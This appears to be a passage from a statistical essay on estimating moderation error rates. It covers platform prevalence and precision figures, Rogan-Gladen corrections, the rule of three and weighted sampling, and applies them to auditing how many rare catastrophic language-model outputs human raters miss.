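Prevalence measures what people still see after moderation. To measure how often moderators and automated systems act against harmless posts, Meta draws a separate sample from the content it has acted against, usually by removing it. Reviewers label the sample again, and the share they confirm as violating is the precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the method, which also produces a 95% interval.

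Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) included the company's global precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the first time. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is much smaller because it divides the same mistakes by everything people posted, most of which was never at risk of removal.

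Precision can also change quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, a software bug briefly caused mistaken removals to more than double, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's figures for the first half of 2026, from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), appear below with YouTube's rate for late 2024.

| Measure | Sampled from | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prevalence, second quarter of 2026 | Views | Nudity and sexual activity: 0.07–0.08% on Facebook. Graphic violence: 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, 0.14–0.15% on Instagram |
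| YouTube's violative view rate, last quarter of 2024 | Video views | 0.08–0.09% |
| Meta's precision, end of first half of 2026 | Content it acted against | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram |

None of these measures is a miss rate. To calculate one, Meta would need to know how much violating content users posted in total, including what it never found. It can't get that total by combining prevalence and precision, because prevalence counts views and precision counts posts, many of which Meta removes before anyone sees them.

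Meta also publishes a proactive rate, which is the share of the content it acted against that it found before any user reported it. For terrorist propaganda on Facebook in late 2021, this rate was 97.7%. The rate is easily mistaken for the share of all violations caught, but it leaves out posts that neither Meta nor its users noticed. It would still have been 97.7% if those posts had outnumbered the ones Meta acted against.

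### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services that moderate content to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated systems. Very large platforms must also break these indicators down by official EU language, which can expose a system that works well in English but poorly in Maltese.

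Article 15 doesn't specify how to calculate an error rate, and different methods can give very different results. One platform might count the removals it later reversed. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook acted against 17.4 million pieces of content as hate speech and restored 293,000, or 1.7%. Another platform might relabel a random sample of removals, as Meta does to measure precision, and find that 9% were wrong. The first method misses every mistake that nobody challenges or notices, so the platform with the lower published error rate could easily be the less accurate one.

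Both methods use the company's own later decision as the reference label, and neither counts the harmful posts that the automated system missed. A system that removed only the most blatant violations could have an error rate near zero by either method. Accuracy across all posts would count these misses, but they barely change it when violations are rare.

Comparisons also require figures for similar services. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 lists official removal orders separately for services including Search, Maps and YouTube. In its report on Facebook for April to September 2024, Meta warned that it could not always provide data for Facebook alone.

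### Outside reviews that left out the labels

The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. It tested the company's controls and the calculation of the published numbers, and concluded that Meta had stated both fairly in all material respects. It expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had labeled content correctly, and it did not examine the appendix in which Meta explains its sampling and promises at least two reviewers per item.

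Barnett reviewed YouTube's statistical method and called it "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He read internal documents and interviewed staff, but did not see the underlying data or code, or evaluate the quality of the labels. He still thought labeling errors were unlikely to be common, because YouTube tests its raters, gives them feedback and lets them consult experienced colleagues.

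Even uncommon errors can matter when violations are rare. YouTube's reported rate of violating views was about 0.18% when Barnett wrote. If raters had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless views, those mistakes would have made up more than half of the violations they reported. Google acknowledges in its *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* that the published intervals do not account for rater quality.

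### Correcting for imperfect raters

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard solution, the Rogan-Gladen correction, is the earlier formula for working back from recorded labels to true prevalence, written with sensitivity ($Se$, one minus the miss rate) and specificity ($Sp$, one minus the false-flag rate). If $\pi$ is the true prevalence, the share of views that raters flag is

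$$r = \pi\, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

The first term is the real violations that raters catch, and the second is their false flags. Collecting the terms with $\pi$ gives

$$r = \pi\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose raters flag 0.30% of sampled views, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8%. The true prevalence is then 0.001/0.798, or about 0.13%. In a sample of 100,000 views, raters would flag 300, of which 200 were harmless, and miss 25 violating ones. The next table shows what happens when the raters are slightly better or worse.

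| Sensitivity | Specificity | True prevalence if raters flag 0.30% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.38% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.25% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 0.13% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 0.17% |
| 100% | 99.8% | 0.10% |

Lowering the assumed specificity from 100% to 99.7% reduces the estimated prevalence from 0.38% to zero, because false flags alone would then account for every flagged view. Raising the assumed sensitivity from 60% to 100% only lowers the estimate from 0.17% to 0.10%. When violations are this rare, the estimate depends mainly on how often raters flag harmless content, since there is so much more of it.

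A larger sample doesn't reduce the error from false flags, because their number grows in proportion to the sample. Stratification doesn't remove the error either. In Barnett's example, raters would find about one real violation a day in the lowest-risk stratum. If they also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless views, they would add two false violations a day, and the weights would scale up all three.

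Taking the majority vote of three raters would cut a false-flag rate of 0.2% to about 0.001%, but only if the raters err independently. A news report that shows a terrorist group's flag, for example, might mislead most of them.

YouTube's published rate limits how often its raters can have wrongly flagged harmless views. They flagged about 0.085% of views in late 2024, so their specificity must have been at least about 99.9%. The true rate is still quite uncertain. With a sensitivity of 80%, it would be 0.11% if there were no false flags and 0.04% if raters wrongly flagged one harmless view in 2,000. Both figures fall outside the published interval of 0.08% to 0.09%.

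The long decline in YouTube's rate is more trustworthy than the rate's exact level. If the raters' error rates stay the same, their false flags add nearly the same amount to every quarter's figure and largely cancel out in comparisons between quarters. False flags at a constant rate could have made up at most about 0.09 points of the roughly 0.67% reported in 2017, so they can't explain the fall. A change in how strictly raters apply the rules could explain part of it. Changes to the rules can also affect the rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in early 2025 to a stricter policy on online gambling.

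Changes in how reviewers label samples can substantially alter measured prevalence. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an increase larger than the width of either interval. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in labeling that resulted from better reviewer training and changes to reviewers' workflow. Reviewers may have started to catch about 50% more violations, or to flag one more harmless view in every 3,000; the published figures are consistent with both explanations. Better training had also raised the measured prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

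Another change in labeling may make the newest figures harder to interpret. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In those reports, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the drop to language models that found violations its earlier systems had missed. That may be right, but some of the drop could come from the new labels if the AI tools also labeled the samples differently from people.

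Estimates of precision are affected more by reviewers overlooking violations than by reviewers wrongly flagging harmless posts, because most removed posts do break the rules. If reviewers recognize only 95% of the violations among removed posts, a measured precision of 91% corresponds to a true precision of about 96%, whether their specificity is 99.8% or 95%. So reviewers who overlook violations could make Meta's enforcement look less accurate than it is.

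A company that knew its raters' sensitivity and specificity could apply these corrections to its own figures, but specificity is hard to measure precisely enough. To distinguish a specificity of 99.8% from 99.7% with reasonable confidence, an auditor would need trustworthy reference labels for roughly 38,000 harmless views. The auditor's own false-flag rate would also have to be far below 0.1%.

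## How precisely error on rare catastrophic cases can be estimated

Terrorist propaganda is so rare in Meta's samples that the company can publish only an upper limit on its prevalence. The worst outputs of a language model may be even rarer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people use these models so widely that behavior nobody saw during development is likely to appear after release.

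In an invented example, a language model has produced 1,000,000 outputs, and 100 of them are truly catastrophic, such as working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. Raters labeled 80 of these catastrophic and every other output harmless, so their miss rate is 20%. Of the 999,920 "harmless" labels, 20 are wrong, or about one in 50,000. An auditor knows about the 80 cases and wants to estimate how many the raters missed.

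### The rule of three

If 20 catastrophic outputs are among nearly a million labeled "harmless", an auditor who reads a random sample of 10,000 will find none of them about 82% of the time.

If a share $p$ of the "harmless" outputs is really catastrophic, the chance that $n$ random ones are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

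The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

If an audit of 10,000 "harmless" labels finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.03%, or about 300 hidden cases. The raters' miss rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 79% (300/380). The auditor has shown that at least 99.97% of the "harmless" labels are right, but can't tell whether the raters caught every catastrophic output or only about one in five.

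Finding one hidden case would not help much. It would raise the estimated number of hidden cases from zero to 100 and the estimated miss rate to 56%, but the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 3% to 87%.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz had the same difficulty when they tested a model trained to compare secret passwords without leaking information (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2026). Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, which by the rule of three is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.15%. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to measure how much the training had helped.

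To lower the bound to 20 hidden cases, the auditor would need $3/n \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 20$, or 150,000 clean audits. (The exact figure is just under 140,000, because the auditor never draws the same output twice.) At a minute per output, 150,000 audits would take 2,500 hours. If 20 cases were hidden, the audits would probably not all be clean, because the sample would contain three hidden cases on average and would contain none only about 4% of the time. If the auditor found three, the estimate would be 20 hidden cases, with an interval from about 5 to 55, so the miss rate would be between 6% and 41%.

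Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a general formula for this problem. If the auditor samples from all outputs, without using the existing labels to narrow the search, the standard error of the miss rate $m$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n\pi}}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. Only the $n\pi$ catastrophic outputs in the sample provide any information about misses. For a standard error of five percentage points in the invented audit, the formula requires 640,000 labels. The standard error of overall accuracy has no $\pi$ in the denominator, which is why accuracy is so much easier to measure.

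### Elusion tests in legal review

Lawyers regularly audit documents judged irrelevant, a task similar to auditing content labeled harmless. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for those relevant to the case, usually with software that learns from reviewers' decisions. An elusion test draws a random sample from the documents the lawyers plan to discard. *Review validation statistics*, a guide from the review software company Relativity, defines the elusion rate as the percentage of documents that are relevant but might not be handed over.

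In Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, users choose a confidence level and a margin of error, which determine the sample size. The usual choices of 95% confidence and a margin of five percentage points require about 385 documents, which can be far too few for rare cases. If an auditor read a sample of 385 outputs labeled "harmless" and found no catastrophic ones, the 95% upper limit would still be nearly 7,800 catastrophic outputs per million.

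ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by an association of specialists in electronic evidence, argues against fixed sample sizes. It bases the calculation on how many relevant documents the review found, how many it discarded, the share of relevant documents it is supposed to find, and the expected elusion rate. If $R$ is the required share, the highest acceptable elusion rate is

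$$\frac{\text{found} \times (1-R)}{R \times \text{discarded}}$$

Suppose a legal team has found 20,000 relevant documents, discarded 80,000 documents and needs to find at least 80% of all the relevant ones. It can tolerate 5,000 relevant documents in the discard pile, an elusion rate of 6.25%. A sample of a few hundred would usually be enough to check this. For the catastrophic outputs, the same 80% target allows an elusion rate of only 0.002%, and checking that would again take 150,000 audits.

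An elusion test can also make a review look better than it was. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling documents that people have already reviewed, both those marked relevant and those marked irrelevant. If a reviewer wrongly marks a relevant document as irrelevant, a test that samples only unreviewed documents won't count it as a miss. If reviewers mark irrelevant documents as relevant, the count of relevant documents found is too high.

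*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (Grossman, 2021) reports that, as of January 2021, there was no official standard for review software or the methods used to validate it, and no organization certified either.

### Reading the most suspicious outputs first

An auditor can find far more of the missed cases by using a classifier to choose what to read. Suppose a classifier ranks the 999,920 "harmless" outputs by how dangerous they look, and the top 10,000 contain 18 of the 20 missed cases. A random sample of the same size would contain 0.2 on average. Correcting those 18 labels lowers the miss rate from 20% to 2%.

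But the auditor can't show that it is that low. Finding 18 cases at the top of the ranking is consistent with two more further down, but also with 200 disguised so well that the classifier ranked them as harmless. Even if all 18 were in the top 2,000 and the next 8,000 were clean, the classifier might only have run out of cases it could recognize.

To check the other 989,920 outputs, the auditor reads a random 10,000 of them, which will almost certainly contain no catastrophic cases. By the rule of three, about 297 could still be hidden among the 989,920, so the corrected labels might miss up to 297 of 395 catastrophic outputs, or 75%. For the original labels, the possible miss rate has narrowed from 0–79% to 18–80%, because the 18 finds raised the lower limit without improving the upper one.

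### Weighted samples

The auditor can combine the two samples into one estimate by giving each find a weight. This is called two-phase sampling, because every output first gets a cheap score and a sample then gets a careful label. If output $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of selection, the estimated number of missed cases is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the output turns out to be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A missed case that had a one in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 cases. In repeated audits it would be drawn once in 50 times on average, so it contributes exactly one case to the average estimate. The method therefore has no bias, however poor the ranking is, as long as every output has some chance of selection.

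In the example, the auditor read all of the top 10,000, so each of the 18 finds there has a weight of 1. A find among the rest would have a weight of 99. About 98% of the time, the audit finds none among the rest and the estimate is 18. About 2% of the time, it finds one and the estimate is 117. These estimates average out to the correct 20, but no single audit would give 20.

The usual formula for a confidence interval makes this worse, because it gives an interval from 18 to 18 when all the cases found come from the part that the auditor read completely. A more realistic interval would combine those 18 cases with the rule of three for the rest, and run from 18 to 315.

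The variance of the estimate shows which cases cause the trouble. If the auditor selects outputs independently, it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{M}) = \sum_{\text{missed cases}} \frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}$$

A missed case adds 0 to this sum if the auditor is certain to read it, and 359 if the auditor has a one in 360 chance of reading it. One dangerous output with a very low score can therefore contribute more variance than all the others combined.

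Suppose the auditor can do 20,000 audits and divides the ranking into a top tier of 10,000 outputs, a middle tier of 90,000 and a bottom tier with the rest. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated number of missed cases under four designs, with a true number of 20 in each.

| Which outputs the auditor reads | 18 missed cases in top tier, 2 in middle | 18 in top, 1 in middle, 1 in bottom | 17 in top, 3 in bottom |
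|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 at random | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| All of top, 10,000 of the rest | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| All of top, 7,500 of middle, 2,500 of bottom | 5 | 19 | 33 |
| Halfway between the designs in the first and third rows | 7 | 11 | 17 |

The three-tier design works very well if the bottom tier is safe, as the classifier predicts. If that tier contains three cases, the design does slightly worse than one that ignores the classifier. Even if the auditor finds no cases in 2,500 audits of the bottom tier, the tier could still contain up to about 1,080.

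In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show the same failure with real survey data. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate by concentrating the sample on people whose answers a model was unsure about. Because they had trained the model on little data, its uncertainty estimates were poor, and the approval estimate was less precise than one from a plain random sample. Their remedy is to mix the two designs, as in the last row of the table, and to choose the proportions by estimating where the model makes errors. With enough data and good estimates of those errors, the mixture is at least as precise as either design alone. But auditors of catastrophic outputs would have very few known errors to estimate from.

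Li and colleagues also show that an auditor who does know where the errors are gets the most precise estimate by selecting each output with probability proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. In the example, an output in the top 10,000 is about 900 times as likely to be a missed case as one of the others, so the auditor would read the top outputs at 30 times the rate. With 20,000 audits, the auditor would read fewer than half of the top 10,000 and about 15,400 of the rest. The standard deviation would fall from 14 to 12, but the auditor would find only about eight of the missed cases instead of 18. I think most safety teams should accept the slightly less precise estimate in order to find the ten additional cases.

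Marchant and Rubinstein propose a form of adaptive importance sampling, which does not require the auditor to start with a good ranking. The auditor labels outputs in batches and uses each batch to adjust the selection chances for the next. The method matched or beat the alternatives in six of their seven tests. However, the adjustments depend on finding some cases, and the auditor may find none if the catastrophe is of an unfamiliar kind.

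### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to get more out of a small audit is to start with a model's verdicts on all the outputs and use the audit to correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average such as prevalence with

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(f(x_j) - y_j\bigr)$$

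Here $f$ is the prediction for an output, 1 for catastrophic and 0 for harmless, and $y$ is the auditor's label. The first term is the share of all $N$ outputs that the model flags. The second term is a correction, equal to the average amount by which the predictions exceed the auditor's labels in a random sample of $n$ outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the rectifier. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

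The auditor can use the recorded labels as the predictions. They flag 80 outputs, and the auditor checks 10,000 of the million at random. If the sample contains no label errors, the estimate is 80 catastrophic outputs. If it contains one missed case, the correction adds 100 and the estimate is 180. The standard error is about 45 cases, compared with 100 for an auditor who ignores the recorded labels and only counts catastrophic outputs in the sample.

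That is a real gain, but it doesn't get around the rule of three. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{\pi} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two variances are those of the prediction errors and of the predictions. When the sample contains no errors, which happens 82% of the time, the first term is zero. The interval then runs from about 62 to 98 and excludes the true number, 100. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this kind of interval works for large samples, but 10,000 is not large when it contains an average of 0.2 errors. They also provide intervals that are valid for small samples, which would have to be much wider here.

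A less accurate model can make the estimate worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out the variance when the predictions come from a language model that answers yes or no. When harm is rare and $N$ is very large, the formula reduces to roughly

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\pi m + (1-\pi) f}{n}$$

with $m$ and $f$ now standing for the model's miss rate and false-flag rate. The numerator is the model's overall error rate. Without the model, the numerator would be about $\pi$, the prevalence. The model therefore helps only if it makes fewer errors in total than there are catastrophic outputs. In the invented audit, it would have to be wrong less than once in 10,000 outputs. A model that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless outputs would raise the standard error from 100 cases to about 320.

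Such a model could still be useful for ranking outputs. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), by Zrnic and Candès, combines the two approaches. It uses the model's predictions where the model is confident, concentrates audits where it is uncertain, and divides each correction by the output's chance of being selected for audit. If the model is confidently wrong about a disguised case, the correction will be rare and very large, as with the heavily weighted finds in the bottom tier.

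### Seeding known cases

An auditor can also estimate the miss rate by planting known catastrophic cases. Suppose experts write 300 such outputs and mix them unannounced into the raters' work. If the raters catch all 300, the rule of three limits the miss rate to 3/300, or 1%. With 80 real cases found, that would imply at most about one hidden case. An auditor sampling at random would have to read about 95% of the outputs labeled harmless to establish the same limit.

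The bound applies only to cases like the seeds. Raters who miss 20% of such cases on average would have practically no chance of catching all 300 seeds. So if the raters catch every seed but miss 20 of the 100 real cases, the seeds must have been easier than the real cases, as gold items often are.

More varied seeds would help, but there would be fewer of each kind. With ten seeds for each of 30 kinds of catastrophe, raters could catch all ten of one kind and their miss rate for that kind could still be as high as 26%. Seeds also make catastrophic outputs four times as common in the raters' work, which may change how many they miss.

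Airports have used seeding for years, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Supervisors use the share each screener detects as a performance measure. At many airports, European rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 of these images. Screeners at the European airport they studied detected 88% of the images. The researchers included extra images that screeners had missed and weighted the results to correct for this. The raters considered 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small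 purse. The raters found 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with bags.

Unrealistic images could make screeners look better than they are. If they detected 97% of the unrealistic images, for instance, an overall rate of 88% would mean they detected only about 83% of the realistic ones. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of a projected image instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since about two thirds of the images seemed realistic. Realism is harder to check for catastrophic text, because experts may have seen few genuine examples to compare the seeds with.

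### Two detection channels

If a second, separate method also finds catastrophic outputs, the overlap between the two gives another estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose that the raters found 80 cases, that reports from users led to 50 confirmed cases, and that 40 cases are in both groups. The raters caught 40 of the 50 that users reported, or 80%. If they caught 80% of all cases, the total is

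$$\hat{N} = \frac{80 \times 50}{40} = 100$$

Together, the two channels found 90 different cases, and both missed about ten more. The estimated total of about 100 has a standard error of 5, which gives an interval from about 90 to 110 cases and a miss rate for the raters between 11% and 27%. This estimate is far more precise than one from a random audit of 150,000 outputs.

The method is called capture-recapture. The estimate that both of Redwood's raters missed 19 injuries used the same reasoning. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses its use for manufacturing defects found by two imperfect inspectors, and *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a modern version to deaths in the Gaza conflict. All versions extrapolate from the cases somebody found to those nobody found, so they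 need an assumption about how the two groups are related.

The simple formula assumes independence, meaning that users are as likely to report a case the raters missed as one they caught. To see how much this matters, let $\psi$ be the odds that users report a case the raters caught, divided by the odds that they report one the raters missed. Under independence, $\psi$ is 1. The number of cases missed by both channels is then

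$$\psi \times \frac{40 \times 10}{40} = 10\psi$$

because 40 cases were found only by raters, 10 only by users and 40 by both.

| $\psi$ | Missed by both channels | True total | Raters' miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 95 | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 20% |
| 3 | 30 | 120 | 33% |
| 10 | 100 | 190 | 58% |

Every row fits the counts of 80, 50 and 40 exactly, so the data can't show which is right. Values above 1 seem more likely, since blatant cases are easier for both raters and users to notice. The same problem is common in public health and population surveys, where *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that positive dependence between lists leads to underestimates. The estimate of 100 cases is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

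The formula can also overestimate the total if the second channel concentrates on what the first one missed. For example, a team that searched only the outputs labeled "harmless" would find no overlap, and the formula would give an infinite total.

An auditor can guarantee that the two channels are independent by making the second a random sample of all outputs, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains. This works for diseases that affect a few percent of people, but catastrophic outputs are much rarer. At a rate of one in 10,000, the auditor would have to read half a million outputs, on average, to find 50 catastrophic cases.

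### The auditor's own errors

All these calculations assume that the auditor recognizes every catastrophic output and never flags a harmless one. If the auditor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, a random sample of 10,000 "harmless" labels will produce, on average, ten false finds and 0.2 real ones. Anyone who counted them all as real would estimate about 1,020 hidden cases and a miss rate of 93%.

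Subtracting the expected number of false finds, as the Rogan-Gladen correction does, would not help much. The actual number varies by about three from sample to sample, and each find represents 100 cases in the full dataset. The corrected estimate would still have a standard error of about 320 cases, even if the auditor's false-flag rate were known exactly.

Checking the finds again is better. There are only about ten, so the auditor can send each to several experts, mixed with clean outputs so that the experts don't know which ones the auditor flagged. The experts must be very reliable, though. If they wrongly confirm one false find in 20, an average of 0.5 false finds will remain, still more than the 0.2 real ones. If they wrongly confirm one in 100, an average of 0.1 will remain, and about two thirds of the confirmed finds will be real.

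Rechecking the cases an auditor finds doesn't correct for the ones the auditor misses. Like Meta's upper limits, the bound after 10,000 clean audits has to rise to allow for them. If the auditor misses 20% of catastrophic outputs, the bound rises from 300 hidden cases to 375. If the auditor can't recognize some kind of catastrophe, the audit sets no limit on how many such cases there are. Seeds and user reports don't set one either if the experts who write the seeds or confirm the reports can't recognize that kind.

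### Audits of child-abuse labels

Child sexual abuse material is one of the few kinds of extreme content with published checks of its labels. Hotlines and police keep databases of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of images and videos that reviewers have confirmed as abusive. Online platforms use these hashes to block copies automatically, so one wrong label can affect many services.

In 2023, Concentrix audited the list kept by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organization. According to the company's letter (Concentrix, 2024), nine moderators checked all 538,922 images and videos against the legal definition, and every item received two independent reviews. They found 59 exceptions, or about 0.01%. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were cartoons or anime, two files were damaged, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person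 was a child. NCMEC removed all 59.

Because the moderators reviewed every item, the result has no sampling error, but it depends on how well they worked. They finished in eight weeks and spent 40% to 65% of their time on reviews. Assuming eight-hour days, they had about four to six seconds per review, and the list was mostly videos. They also knew that NCMEC had already classified every item as abusive, and almost all of them were, so tired moderators could easily have overlooked some of the rare wrong labels.

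Concentrix's audit provides no miss rate because it covered only items already on the list. In the invented example, this would mean checking the 80 outputs that raters flagged and none of the 999,920 they called harmless.

*Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) tested how consistently experts label this material. In May 2025, Dutch police reviewers sorted 2,031 images and videos into child abuse, animal pornography and "Other". When two reviewers could not see earlier votes, they agreed on 89.4% of files, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. When they could, agreement rose to 97.1% and kappa to 0.89. The reviewers judged a different set of files in each condition, which may explain some of the increase. But Rottier and colleagues also suspect that reviewers followed earlier votes, which would hide uncertainty.

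Agreement of 89.4% among specialists is worrying if an auditor's false-flag rate must be below 0.1%. But a police expert chose the items to cover a range of ages and severity rather than at random, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary police work. Some disagreements arose because only one reviewer recognized that an image belonged to a known series, and belonging to one can make an otherwise legal image illegal.

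Other disagreements suggest that reviewers miss some abusive items. One reviewer said they would choose "Other" when a person looked underage but they weren't certain. This reduces false flags in the database but leaves out some real abuse. Some organizations also require three positive votes before they add an item. If each reviewer independently missed 10% of abusive items, about 27% of those items would fail to get three positive votes in the first three reviews. At one organization, disputed items stay in a queue and may get further reviews, so some of them would enter the database later.

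To measure what reviewers miss, the police could draw a random sample from the items that everyone had sorted into "Other", mix in some confirmed abuse images, and have different experts label them all blind. If 3,000 sampled "Other" items all turned out to be correctly labeled, at most about 0.1% of the "Other" pile would be abusive. In a pile of a million files, that could still be about 1,000 missed images or videos.
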